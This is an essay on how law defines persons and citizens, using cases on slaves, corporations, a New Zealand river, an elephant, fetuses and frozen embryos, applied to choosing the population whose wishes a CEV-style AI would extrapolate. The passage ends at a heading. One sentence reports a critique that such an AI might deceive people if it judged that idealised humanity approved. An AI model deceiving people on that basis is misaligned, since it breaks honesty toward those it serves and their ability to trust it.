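# How law decides who counts as a person or citizen, and what that offers for defining an AI's extrapolation base

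## The extrapolation base and the parts of a membership rule

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do once its makers can trust it to pursue a complicated goal. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), published by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it would act where they would broadly agree. It would not take orders or apply a moral code written by its programmers.

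A calculation of that kind must start from a population, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extrapolation base in *Superintelligence* (2014). Writers on AI have said fairly little about how to decide who belongs in it. Lawmakers have had far more practice with such decisions, since a state cannot tax, count, protect or punish people without rules on who is a person, who is a citizen, and when a life begins and ends. Courts and officials have had to apply those rules to foundlings, missing people, and people whom no country accepts as citizens. How much of that experience a designer can use depends on how CEV works and what it leaves unspecified.

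### How CEV works

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's volition is for box B.

The AI would begin with a model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change under four alterations. It would supply true facts the person lacks, as with Fred and the boxes, and give the person more time and ability to think. It would then move the person closer to who they would like to be. For example, suppose Fred hates Steve and has decided to murder him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so the AI would leave the murder out of his volition. Finally, the AI would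 model people as developing in one another's company, because real people's values form that way and Yudkowsky expects social contact to make them kinder.

The next step is to compare different people's wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while even long reflection would be unlikely to produce agreement on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their pizza toppings. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, and he wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer towards one. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

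CEV leaves open what the AI does after that. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a process that runs first and then gives way to whatever fits humanity's extrapolated wishes. That might be a world government, a short list of background rules, or no AI at all.

Nobody knows how to build a CEV system, and Arbital warns against trying it with a first advanced AI. Recent work mostly treats CEV as a forerunner. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI support human flourishing in practical and immediate ways, does not assume that people's flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that a CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, and argues that no such conclusion should override an AI's honesty. Both objections concern the extrapolation and leave the membership question open, because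 an AI that serves many actors with many goals still needs some account of who those actors are.

### Whose wishes?

Bostrom shows that "everybody", the obvious answer to who belongs in the extrapolation base, leaves many cases unsettled. It doesn't specify whether to include embryos and fetuses, or patients who are brain-dead, severely demented, or in a permanent vegetative state. If surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, it is unclear whether each half gets its own weight in the calculation, and whether that weight equals a whole ordinary brain's. It is also unclear whether to include the dead, people not yet born, higher animals and other creatures that can feel, digital minds, and extraterrestrials.

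The hard cases for an extrapolation base raise different problems. It is unclear whether an embryo is a person yet, or whether a brain-dead patient still is one. A split-brain patient is clearly a living human being, but it is unclear how many people to count. People of the far future may well deserve a say, but no one can interview them or scan their brains. A single criterion is unlikely to handle all these cases, and this is one reason to look at legal systems, which developed separate rules for separate problems.

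Bostrom suggests starting with only the adult human beings alive on Earth when the AI comes into existence, running a first extrapolation on them, and letting its result determine whether to widen the base. He suspects that the exact boundary may matter little, since the marginal cases are few compared with the billions of clear ones. That seems right for vegetative patients but is much less convincing for the rest of his list, because future people and digital minds could outnumber the living many times over. Limiting the base to adults also excludes many living people, since children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, according to Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

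### The case for everyone now alive

Yudkowsky proposes a wider base than Bostrom does. His 2004 essay proposes that the programmers start with the billions of humans as they exist today, and Arbital specifies that "existing humans" includes very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI.

Yudkowsky's longest argument is that giving everyone an equal share would remove much of the reason for conflict. If a small team could write its own values into an AI that went on to shape the whole future, every other group would have reason to stop that team or get there first. Yudkowsky tests the idea on a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are competent, cautious and afraid of their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, since he would ignore it. The best advice they could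 hope he might follow is to include the whole world, and by their own reasoning they should follow it too. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to someone who wants the world for himself. He would remove the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, which leaves little argument for a private dictatorship.

Arbital gives the other two reasons. One is simplicity. "The people who are still alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people who cannot negotiate every detail may converge on because it stands out. It also covers everybody in the present political process. The other reason is that ignoring the powerless would be shabby. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot vote for the project or obstruct it, but they will live in the future it creates. Their relatives might also object if they were ignored.

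These reasons fit together less well than they first appear to, as Arbital's explanation for excluding other mammals shows. Its first reply is that including animals might be a mistake that reflection would expose, and if it isn't, extrapolated humans will look after the animals' welfare anyway. The second is that extrapolated animals might want very strange things. The third is that people who care about animals can fairly use some of their own influence to protect them. Arbital concedes that the first two replies alone would equally justify a project team in extrapolating only itself. The exclusion therefore depends on the third, which rests on the fact that animals cannot sponsor the project, permit it, or get angry about it.

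Infants cannot do those things either, so they would be excluded if membership followed from the power to make trouble. If it follows instead from decency towards the powerless, it is hard to see why it should be limited to humans. Neither principle fully supports drawing the boundary around living humans, though the choice relies partly on each.

One commenter on the Arbital page disputes the claim of simplicity. A rich person might propose weights that follow present influence, a traditionalist might want to include every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these options is a strong Schelling point. Moreover, if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural policy is to give each party enough influence to keep it from defecting, and equal shares would drastically cut the influence of almost every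 researcher, investor and regulator involved. This objection is serious because, although "everyone alive" may still be the easiest equal-share rule to state, the argument from simplicity assumes that rival groups would converge on it, which is an empirical question.

Bostrom also expects people who want a larger share of the future to find respectable grounds for excluding others from the base, for instance that the sponsor paid for the AI and so deserves to own the result. He answers that the project exposes all of humanity to an enormous risk, and that only a stake in the benefits is large enough to compensate for it. Others may argue that much of humanity has evil preferences. He grants that nobody knows how far this is true, and adds that the people most eager to exclude others may be among the worst.

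Arbital sketches a check against bad majorities. The AI would first extrapolate everyone. It would then extrapolate only those who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and give them a single yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore others' welfare if they held unchecked power. The contributors would then vote once more, and a second "no" would shut the system down. In effect, this adds a second, much smaller population that can reject the outcome.

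### Why the first members cannot come from the process itself

Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these questions by letting the AI find out who ought to count. He classes CEV as a form of social choice, the derivation of one group decision from many individual views. Every such procedure, he says, must start with decisions about standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them). A running process can reconsider any of the three, but how it does so depends on how its designers first set it up.

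His example is the vote for women. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The electorate did widen itself, but someone had already decided who could vote on the change. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Designers can make this decision without noticing. Baum describes a self-driving car that learns how fast to travel from its passengers' habits. This seemingly modest engineering choice gives standing to the passengers but not to the people outside who live with the car's pollution. He cites a study in which programming alone changed such vehicles' energy use per mile by 13%.

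Yudkowsky says much the same himself ("The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision"), so the argument does not really refute him. He replies that a later round can correct the first one. He would let the majority's extrapolated wishes determine whether to extend "citizenship" to chimpanzees. The disagreement is over how far to trust that correction. Bostrom warns that requiring broad agreement could let an ungenerous minority inside the base block protection for animals or digital minds outside it. Arbital gives the opposite prediction, on the grounds that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so a small group that strongly opposed it should prevail.

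Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, develops this point with two deliberately bad proposals. One extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only men. Either might turn out well if the insiders, on reflection, cared enough about everyone else. Most people would still reject both, because the outsiders' interests would count only as far as the insiders happened to care about them. Moret holds that animals and digital minds are in the same position under ordinary CEV, and cites factory farming as evidence of how humans treat such outsiders. That evidence concerns unreflective humans, and CEV is meant to correct for unreflectiveness, so it doesn't show that the extrapolated majority would be cruel, but it does show how badly outsiders could fare if the correction failed. Moret allows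 that other considerations might still favour the humans-only version.

### Two ways to define a population

Moret's alternative would admit all sentient beings. It differs from Yudkowsky's in form as well as in size, because it is a property definition, which includes anything that has a named feature. "Every human being alive at noon on a given day" is a pointing definition, which picks out an actual group without requiring the designer to explain what makes its members special.

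A property definition can cover beings nobody foresaw, but the designer must choose the right property and the AI must be able to detect it. Baum notes that research on whether fish are sentient has been inconclusive. A property definition also doesn't limit how many beings can qualify. Digital minds are easy to copy, so if they qualify, they could far outnumber biological voters.

Pointing to a group on a past date fixes the number of members, but looks arbitrary to anyone just outside the group. Defining something by pointing also carries a technical risk. Bostrom imagines programmers who define time for an AI by pointing to a clock; the AI may then conclude that it can change the time by moving the hands. Similarly, if the base is defined as "whoever is on this register", the AI might conclude that it can change the base by editing the register.

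In practice the two forms mix. "Every human being alive at noon" still relies on the properties of being human and being alive, and someone must decide whether a fetus or a patient on a ventilator has them at noon. Arbital lists retrievable cryonics patients among the powerless people it would include. These are people whose bodies were frozen in the hope of later revival, and the law counts them as dead.

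### The six parts of a membership rule

A membership rule determines who belongs to a population, and a complete one has six parts. The first is a starting population, the people who are members on the first day. The next three are rules for gaining membership by birth, for admitting outsiders, and for ending membership through death or otherwise. The fifth is a default for anyone the first four parts don't cover. The sixth is a means of proof, without which nobody could apply the rule to an actual person.

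Irish citizenship law has all six parts. The *Irish Nationality and Citizenship Act, 1956*, started with the people who were already citizens and set rules for admitting others by birth, descent or naturalization. Under a later amendment, as published by Better Regulation, a child born in Ireland without citizenship may qualify for admission after a year's continuous residence plus two years in total over the preceding eight, but the minister has "absolute discretion". An adult who is taking another nationality can exit by renouncing Irish citizenship. By default, under section 10 in the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the Act, a deserted newborn found in the state counts as born on the island of Ireland to at least one Irish citizen, unless someone proves otherwise. For proof, people who claim citizenship by birth or descent can apply for a certificate of nationality.

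By comparison, "everyone now alive" leaves most parts of a membership rule unspecified. It supplies a starting population and leaves admission to the members' later wishes. A child born an hour after the start is not included until the next round. Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital gives a rule for someone who dies while the AI is still working, a default for the patient with a divided brain, or a standard of evidence for the AI to establish that a particular member of an uncontacted tribe exists.

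## Why "legal person" and "human being" are different lists

The legal category of "person" doesn't match the human race, so it doesn't give a designer a ready-made starting population. On the usual understanding, a legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties under some legal system. Human beings who qualify are called natural persons, and all other legal persons, such as companies, cities and states, are called juridical persons. Today every human being who has been born is supposed to count as a legal person, but for most of history many did not, or did only for some purposes.

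### Humans who lacked personality

Slavery is the standard example of humans without legal personality, but the law treated slaves as persons in some respects. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), notes that Roman slaves could hold property with their masters' permission, and that the jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both "persons" and "things". In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced sales of slaves as goods, and a slave could not make an enforceable contract. But the state could prosecute a slave for a crime, and the slave could appeal against the conviction.

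Civil death, by contrast, removed legal personality from people who already had it. Under English common law, it applied to monks and nuns who took their vows and to people condemned for the most serious crimes. A monk's heirs inherited at once, as though he had died. France abolished civil death in 1854, but Rhode Island kept a version for prisoners serving life sentences until 2022, when the state's supreme court struck it down in a case brought by two inmates who wanted to sue over injuries. Medieval outlaws lost the protection of the law, but nobody could own them, so Kurki counts them as neither persons nor things.

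### Persons who are not human

The company is the most familiar juridical person, and the idea goes back to Roman law. A company owns property and makes contracts in its own name, so a supplier with an unpaid bill can sue the company instead of every shareholder. American courts go further than most by giving companies some constitutional rights.

Indian courts treat a consecrated Hindu idol as a juridical person. Gifts to a temple can belong to the deity, and a human manager called a shebait looks after them. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then India's final court of appeal, heard a family's dispute over where to keep its idol. The judges held that the idol's own will about its location deserved respect, and they ordered that a neutral representative speak for it. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India awarded the disputed holy site at Ayodhya to a deity but refused to treat the land itself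 as a person.

In 2017, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person with rights, duties and liabilities, through the Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act. The Māori groups with interests in the river nominate one of the two people who act in its name, and the government nominates the other. The Act settled a long dispute over how the government had treated the river and the people who live along it.

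### One status or a bundle

Most lawyers have thought of legal personality as yes-or-no. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View. In its most common form, anything that holds a legal right or duty is a person, and everything else is a thing.

According to the interest theory, a being holds a right when somebody else's duty serves its interests. Laws against cruelty impose duties that serve animals' interests, so animals hold rights, and on the Orthodox View that makes them persons. Hardly any lawyers accept that animals are persons. Requiring persons to have duties as well as rights would exclude animals, but it would also exclude babies.

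Under a third version, a person is anyone who has the *capacity* to hold rights. Kurki replies with an imaginary woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has that capacity, but it would still be odd to call her a legal person.

Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personality as a collection of separable "incidents". The passive incidents require no skill of the holder. These are protection of life, liberty and body, the ability to own things, immunity from being owned, standing in court, and recognition as the victim of a crime. The active incidents are the power to manage one's own affairs, such as by signing contracts, and responsibility for one's own wrongs. A baby has the passive incidents and needs a representative to exercise them, while a sane adult normally has both kinds. Someone can count as a person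 for a limited purpose without having every incident, which explains how some slaves could appeal a conviction but not refuse to be sold. It also explains the position of married women under the old English doctrine of coverture, which merged much of a wife's legal status into her husband's but still required her consent before he could dispose of her land.

The theory doesn't say how many incidents a being needs to become a person, so the boundary is blurred. Kurki accepts this, and reports a simpler rival from Raffael Fasel, who would define persons as the holders of *fundamental* rights. In *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* (2021), a review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, Raimo Siltala complains that Kurki never asks what anyone needs the concept of legal personhood for. That omission is a more serious problem than the blurred boundary for anyone who wants to use the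 concept for a new purpose.

### The elephant Happy

In 2022, New York's highest court decided whether an elephant could use habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding someone. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaigning organisation, had petitioned on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years, to have her moved to a sanctuary. Nobody seriously disputed the evidence from the organisation's experts that elephants are self-aware, have long memories and show empathy.

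In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), the court refused. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ protects humans "because they are humans", and that a species' intelligence or autonomy does not determine who may use it. She added that animals cannot bear legal duties. In her view, companies were not a precedent, because humans act through them, they bear duties, and nobody can lock one up. She also worried about how the opposite ruling would affect farming, pet ownership and medical research, and thought that any such change should be left to the legislature. But she agreed that animals are not mere "things", which leaves them in a middle ground that the Orthodox View rules out.

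Two judges dissented. Judge Rowan Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person", since courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law classed them as property. He also argued that people routinely grant rights to infants, who can't bear duties. Judge Jenny Rivera called the majority's reasoning circular, since it amounted to saying that humans have a right to liberty because they are humans with a right to liberty. She would have made habeas corpus available to any autonomous animal.

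The dissenters are more convincing about duties. DiFiore answered that the human *species* can accept duties, which concedes that an individual's abilities are not what counts. Her stronger objection is that it's unclear where the dissenters would draw the line. Wilson would weigh the value of each confinement against its harm, and Rivera relies on autonomy without defining it, so neither approach gives a judge a way to decide cases about dogs or pigs. The majority's test is easy to apply, but the majority never explains why species should matter.

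### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person, starting with Idaho in 2022. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2026) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ...". A second sentence preserves the status of cities, companies and other entities that Idaho already recognised. The section doesn't define artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a computer simulation of a particular human brain.

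Utah's ban took effect in May 2024 and covers more things, including bodies of water, land and atmospheric gases. It binds courts, rule-making agencies and the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal it. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) defines "legal personhood" as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or those "of a person other than an individual". The second phrase includes companies, but it makes the definition circular by using the word "person". The bill's sponsor told a committee that the bill identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it". Matthew Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, contrasts that remark with the statute's treatment of companies and concludes that "person" has no stable legal meaning, and that legislators use it to express views about who matters. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint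 for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the Utah law is vague and unconstitutional. The suit was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

That article groups North Dakota with Idaho and Utah, but Liebman shows that the North Dakota law is weaker. The original bill would have barred personhood for AI, animals and even companies. Legislators then removed the ban and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. The article also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although it had become law in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), "person" in the Tennessee code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine". The definition in the version first introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837*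 (2025), expressly included corporations, firms and associations.

A similar bill in Oklahoma passed the House by 94 votes to 2 but died in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would define a "person" as a natural person or any entity with legal personhood under state law, excluding AI. It would also declare AI systems "non-sentient" for all legal purposes and forbid anyone to marry one.

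Several of these bills stem from a worry that a company could blame its software for an accident and escape paying. The bundle theory suggests a narrower remedy: since legal responsibility is only one of the many incidents of personhood, a legislature could deny it to AI without deciding whether an AI could ever have interests worth protecting. Idaho and Utah instead withheld the entire bundle. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state measures expires or provides for scientific review, and proposes that such bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. An extrapolation base that excluded digital minds by definition would have the same defect, and there might be no later legislature to repeal it.

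### A tool or a right

Two ideas of what personality is underlie these disputes. Kurki borrows the first from the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine, whose "legalists" hold that lawmakers construct persons and may construct them out of anything. On this view, personality is a tool to be judged by how well it serves its purpose. This fits the juridical persons well. A company's personality lets investors pool their money, an idol's keeps donated property separate from its managers' property, and the Whanganui River's gives someone the authority to go to court on the river's behalf.

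The view that legal personality is only ever a convenience is alarming when applied to human beings. Slave codes also used personality as a tool, giving slaves the incidents of personality that suited slaveholders and withholding the others. Someone who holds this view can call those codes cruel, but can't say that the codes denied slaves a status they were owed.

Under Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone has the right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law", whether or not the state finds that recognition useful. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights repeats the rule in binding form.

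Article 6 is compatible with the tool view for everything that isn't human, because it requires the list to include every human but doesn't forbid additions. It also doesn't specify which rights and powers a person gets. When governments drafted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, they restated that disabled people are persons before the law and added a separate clause giving them "legal capacity on an equal basis with others". On Kurki's reading, the first clause secures the passive incidents and the second concerns the power to make one's own decisions, so a state could honour the first and still let a guardian make all of a disabled person's decisions.

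For an extrapolation base, a guarantee like Article 6 is the safer model for humans, because it covers infants and uncontacted tribes regardless of what they can contribute to the project. But it doesn't answer Rivera, because it assumes without argument that being human is what matters.

### What the word "persons" would import

If a specification tells an AI to extrapolate the wishes of "all persons", a lawyer would take the phrase to include every registered company. One human can register many companies, so giving every person an equal share would let anyone who can afford the filing fees buy extra influence. It is also unclear how an AI would extrapolate a company's wishes, because CEV begins with a model of someone's mind, and the minds behind a company are already in the base as human beings. The Privy Council handled a similar problem by appointing someone to speak for the idol, but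 an AI that did the same for companies would count some people twice.

Limiting the list to "natural persons" would remove the companies, idols and rivers, but would leave the list's purpose undefined. Courts usually decide whether something can own a house, sue or go to prison, rather than whether it is a person in general, and the answers differ even within one state. In New York, a company is a person when it signs a lease but not when it asks for habeas corpus. Kurki's incidents do not include having one's wishes idealised and combined with other people's. The nearest legal equivalent is the vote, which babies lack even though they are full natural persons. A specification therefore has to state whether the AI should consult members' wishes, protect their welfare, or do both. An elephant, for example, could sensibly qualify for protection without being consulted.

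A designer who writes the narrower phrase "natural persons" also chooses when membership begins, because natural persons, in Kurki's account of Western law, are human beings who have been *born*.

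## Birth as the point of entry

Under the common law, the judge-made law that the United States and Australia inherited from England, a child can be the victim of a homicide only once it has been born alive. In the classic statement of this rule, the seventeenth-century English judge Sir Edward Coke wrote that a man who beats a pregnant woman commits a serious misdemeanour but not murder if her child is born dead, and murder if the child is born alive and then dies of the beating. His reason was that the law counts a child as "a reasonable creature, in rerum natura" (in existence) from its live birth.

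The same blow can therefore be a different crime depending on whether the child survives for a moment after delivery. Lawyers still dispute why Coke's contemporaries drew the line there, and their reason affects whether anyone should keep it.

### A rule of proof or a rule about persons

Many American courts and scholars think the rule began as a solution to a problem of evidence. Curran (2009) explains in *Abandonment and Reconciliation* that in Coke's time nobody could confirm a pregnancy until the woman felt the fetus move, usually in the fourth or fifth month. Even then, nobody could tell whether the fetus was healthy. Stillbirths were common, so when a beaten woman delivered a dead child, a prosecutor could not show that the beating had killed it. A live birth proved that the child had been alive when the attacker struck.

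Medieval case law gives this account some support. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Morris* (2004), the Supreme Court of Kentucky traced the rule to a 1348 case in which a court acquitted a man accused of killing a child in the womb, partly because it was difficult to know whether he had killed it. There was no such difficulty in Christopher Morris's case. His pickup truck had hit a couple on their way to hospital for the birth of their daughter, killing the mother and the fetus, and a post-mortem showed that the girl would otherwise have been born healthy. The judges concluded that the reason for the rule no longer applied. They held that a viable fetus (one able to survive outside the womb) was a "human being" under Kentucky's homicide statutes. Because it would have been unfair to apply the new rule retroactively, Morris was not convicted for the fetus's death.

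But a need for proof doesn't explain everything the older judges did. In the 1830s, English judges told juries that killing a child during delivery was not murder until its whole body had left the mother, as the Supreme Court of California's *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970) recounts. Some of them pointed out that a child may start breathing before that. A half-born child who is breathing is plainly alive, so those judges didn't need a complete birth as evidence of life, and they seem to have used it instead to decide who could be a victim of murder.

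There may also be good reasons to keep birth as the legal line, whatever its origin. Savell (2006), in *The Legal Significance of Birth*, asks whether a court that abandoned the line could limit liability to violent strangers, or whether doctors who perform late abortions and pregnant women themselves would become liable too. She argues that birth protects women's control over their own medical treatment and keeps the state from supervising pregnancies. Burin (2014), in *Beyond pragmatism*, notes that most ethicists see birth as a practical line that makes no difference to moral status, which means other practical concerns could outweigh it. Savell's reason is also practical, but it is strong, because nobody can enforce a fetus's interests against its mother without controlling her body.

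The evidentiary account also doesn't establish what should replace birth as the point of entry. Kentucky's judges chose viability, while in the same year its legislature created a crime of fetal homicide that applies from conception. Medical evidence can show whether a fetus was alive and what killed it, but not which stage of development ought to matter.

### A stabbing before birth and a death after it

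The House of Lords' *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997) tested Coke's rule on a child who lived for four months. A man, B, stabbed M, who was 22 to 24 weeks pregnant with his child. M recovered and left hospital still pregnant, but seventeen days after the attack she went into labour and gave birth to a girl, S, who had about a 50% chance of survival. S died after 121 days in intensive care because her lungs had never developed properly. The knife had reached her abdomen in the womb, but surgeons repaired that wound and nobody could show that it had contributed to her death. The prosecution argued that the stabbing had caused the premature birth, which had in turn killed her.

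B had already pleaded guilty to wounding M and received four years in prison. After S died, prosecutors charged him with her murder. The trial judge directed an acquittal on both murder and manslaughter because the fetus had not been a live person when B attacked M. The Attorney General then asked the higher courts to settle the law.

Murder in England requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. B had intended to seriously harm M, but there was no evidence that he had intended to harm the fetus or the child it would become. Under the doctrine of transferred malice, the law treats an attacker who aims at one person and hits another as if he had aimed at the person he hit. The Court of Appeal thought B's intention to harm M was enough for murder, because it regarded the fetus as part of the mother, like her arm or leg.

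In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Mustill disagreed. He wrote that a fetus is not part of its mother in the way her leg is, since it has its own genes and will become someone else. He did not consider it a person either, and called it "a unique organism". To convict B of murder, the court would have to transfer his intention twice, from the mother to the fetus and then from the fetus to a child who did not yet exist. Mustill thought the doctrine that allows such transfers, called transferred malice, had no sound basis even in ordinary cases, and he refused to extend it.

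For manslaughter, the prosecution need only prove an intentional act that was unlawful, likely to harm somebody, and the cause of a death. Stabbing M met the first two conditions, and S's death could meet the third. Lord Hope answered the objection that S had not been alive at the time by comparing a fetus with a corpse. Nobody can harm a corpse any further, but for a fetus "life lies in the future, not the past", and an injury in the womb may still have effects after birth. The Lords therefore held that on these facts B could be guilty of manslaughter but not murder.

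If S had been stillborn, B could not have been guilty of either. Her live birth made her a person, so the law could treat her death as a homicide caused by an attack that took place before she was born. A birth rule can therefore protect people against things that happened before they qualified as persons, provided that they eventually qualify. Under the common law, it does not protect a fetus that an attacker kills in the womb, and legislatures have had to decide whether to add that protection.

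### Keeler and the fetal homicide statutes

In February 1969, Robert Keeler, who was divorcing his wife Teresa, blocked her car on a mountain road in California. She was pregnant by another man. He told her, "I'm going to stomp it out of you," and shoved his knee into her abdomen. The five-pound fetus died of a fractured skull. Expert witnesses estimated that it would have had a 75% to 96% chance of survival if born that day.

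California law defined murder as the unlawful killing of "a human being", in words dating from 1850. The Supreme Court of California held that the legislators of 1850 had meant a person born alive, since that was the settled common-law meaning. They had copied much of their criminal code from New York but left out its separate crime of killing an unborn child by injuring the mother. The majority accepted the prosecutors' point that medicine had advanced enormously since then, but held that only the legislature could create a new crime, and that convicting Keeler under a new reading of an old statute would deny him due process.

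California's legislature changed the murder statute later in 1970 to cover the killing of "a human being, or a fetus", with exceptions for abortion. The new wording lists the fetus separately from human beings, so it protects the fetus without deciding whether it is a person.

According to Curran, 36 American states had laws by 2009 that punished killing a fetus as a form of homicide. He argues that such laws are compatible with abortion rights and can even strengthen them, since they punish people who end a pregnancy against the woman's will. Opponents of these laws fear that giving a fetus legal recognition for one purpose will make it easier to ban abortion.

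That fear has some basis, because courts have sometimes carried recognition from one area of law to another. In *Morris*, the Supreme Court of Kentucky thought it illogical that the estate of a viable fetus could sue for wrongful death while its killer escaped a homicide charge. Alabama's judges reasoned in the other direction in *Mack v. Carmack* (2011), letting parents sue over the death of a fetus too young to survive outside the womb, partly because the state's homicide law already covered such a fetus. A legislature may intend to grant only one protection, but judges may later treat it as a reason to grant others.

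### Frozen embryos in Alabama

The Supreme Court of Alabama based its decision in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024) on *Mack*. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm outside the body, three couples had stored embryos at a fertility clinic in Mobile. In December 2020, a patient from the adjoining hospital wandered into the storage room and picked up several of the embryos. The extreme cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped the embryos, which died. The couples sued under an 1872 law that lets parents recover punitive damages for the death of a "minor child".

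The clinic accepted that the law covered a fetus in the womb but denied that it covered an embryo in a freezer. The couples' lawyers replied that if an unborn child had to be in a womb to count, a toddler grown entirely in an artificial womb would never qualify, because it would never have been in a womb or delivered from one. The majority called such concerns weighty but relied on the statute's wording, which made no exception for location. The majority also cited the evidentiary account of Coke's rule in denying that the old requirement of live birth had ever defined who was a person. Justice Cook, in dissent, thought that Alabamians of 1872 would not have understood "minor child" to include the unborn at all.

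Three large IVF providers in Alabama then suspended treatment, according to ABC News' *Couple drops lawsuit that led to Alabama frozen embryo ruling*. Within weeks, legislators gave providers civil and criminal immunity for the "damage or death of an embryo", and clinics reopened, as WBHM's *Two Alabama IVF providers resume treatment under new law* reports. The new law left the court's definition of "child" in place, so a frozen embryo in Alabama is still a child under the 1872 statute, but its parents have largely lost the power to sue IVF providers for destroying it.

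In May 2024, the Supreme Court of Alabama refused to rehear *LePage*. Justice Sellers dissented, arguing that the decision had disrupted a routine medical procedure for people who had no part in the case and no chance to argue against it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal that October (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). One of the couples whose claims led to the ruling later dropped their suit.

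The uncertainty has spread beyond Alabama. Weinstock (2026), in *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns*, describes Allison and Leanne Mertzman, who lived in California and stored nine embryos in Michigan. In 2022, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, they worried that they could be liable if the embryos were damaged while crossing states with personhood laws, so they asked the clinic to destroy all of them. One couple's decision doesn't show how common this is, but it shows that a law meant to protect embryos can give people a reason to destroy them.

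Reason's *Arizona man awarded $67,500 on behalf of aborted embryo* (2026) reports that a court awarded the man damages on behalf of an embryo that his then wife had aborted in 2018, against the clinic that prescribed the abortion pills. Rinkunas (2026) reports in *Arizona Man Appeals $67,000 Award Over Ex-Wife's Abortion* that he has appealed because the judge did not declare the eight-week embryo a person. His lawyer expects a win to disrupt reproductive rights across the state. Since the man has already been awarded damages, the appeal is about the embryo's legal status.

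### Treating the unborn as already born

Long before these disputes, Roman lawyers found a way to help an unborn child without calling it a person. The jurist Paulus wrote that the law protects a child in the womb as if it already existed whenever its own benefit is at stake. Many modern legal systems keep a version of this fiction, which applies only in the child's favour and, in most of those systems, only if the child is later born alive.

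If a father dies while his partner is pregnant, the fiction lets his child share in the estate as though it had been born before he died. If the child is stillborn, the estate passes as though the child had never existed. The law treats injuries in the womb similarly. Under an English statute of 1976, a child born disabled because of someone's negligence during the pregnancy can sue for damages, but a stillborn child has no claim. The statute protects the mother from most such suits, except those over her negligent driving.

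Under the fiction, nobody has to answer the hardest question about a fetus, which is whether it was a person when the father died or the injury occurred, because its later birth settles whether to treat it as one. A designer could likewise reserve places in an extrapolation base for children conceived before the cut-off and confirm them at birth. Some of those places would remain uncertain for about nine months, so the AI would have to delay its first result or revise it. Frozen embryos would make the wait much longer, since the parties in *LePage* agreed that an embryo can survive in storage for decades.

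### What counts as born and alive

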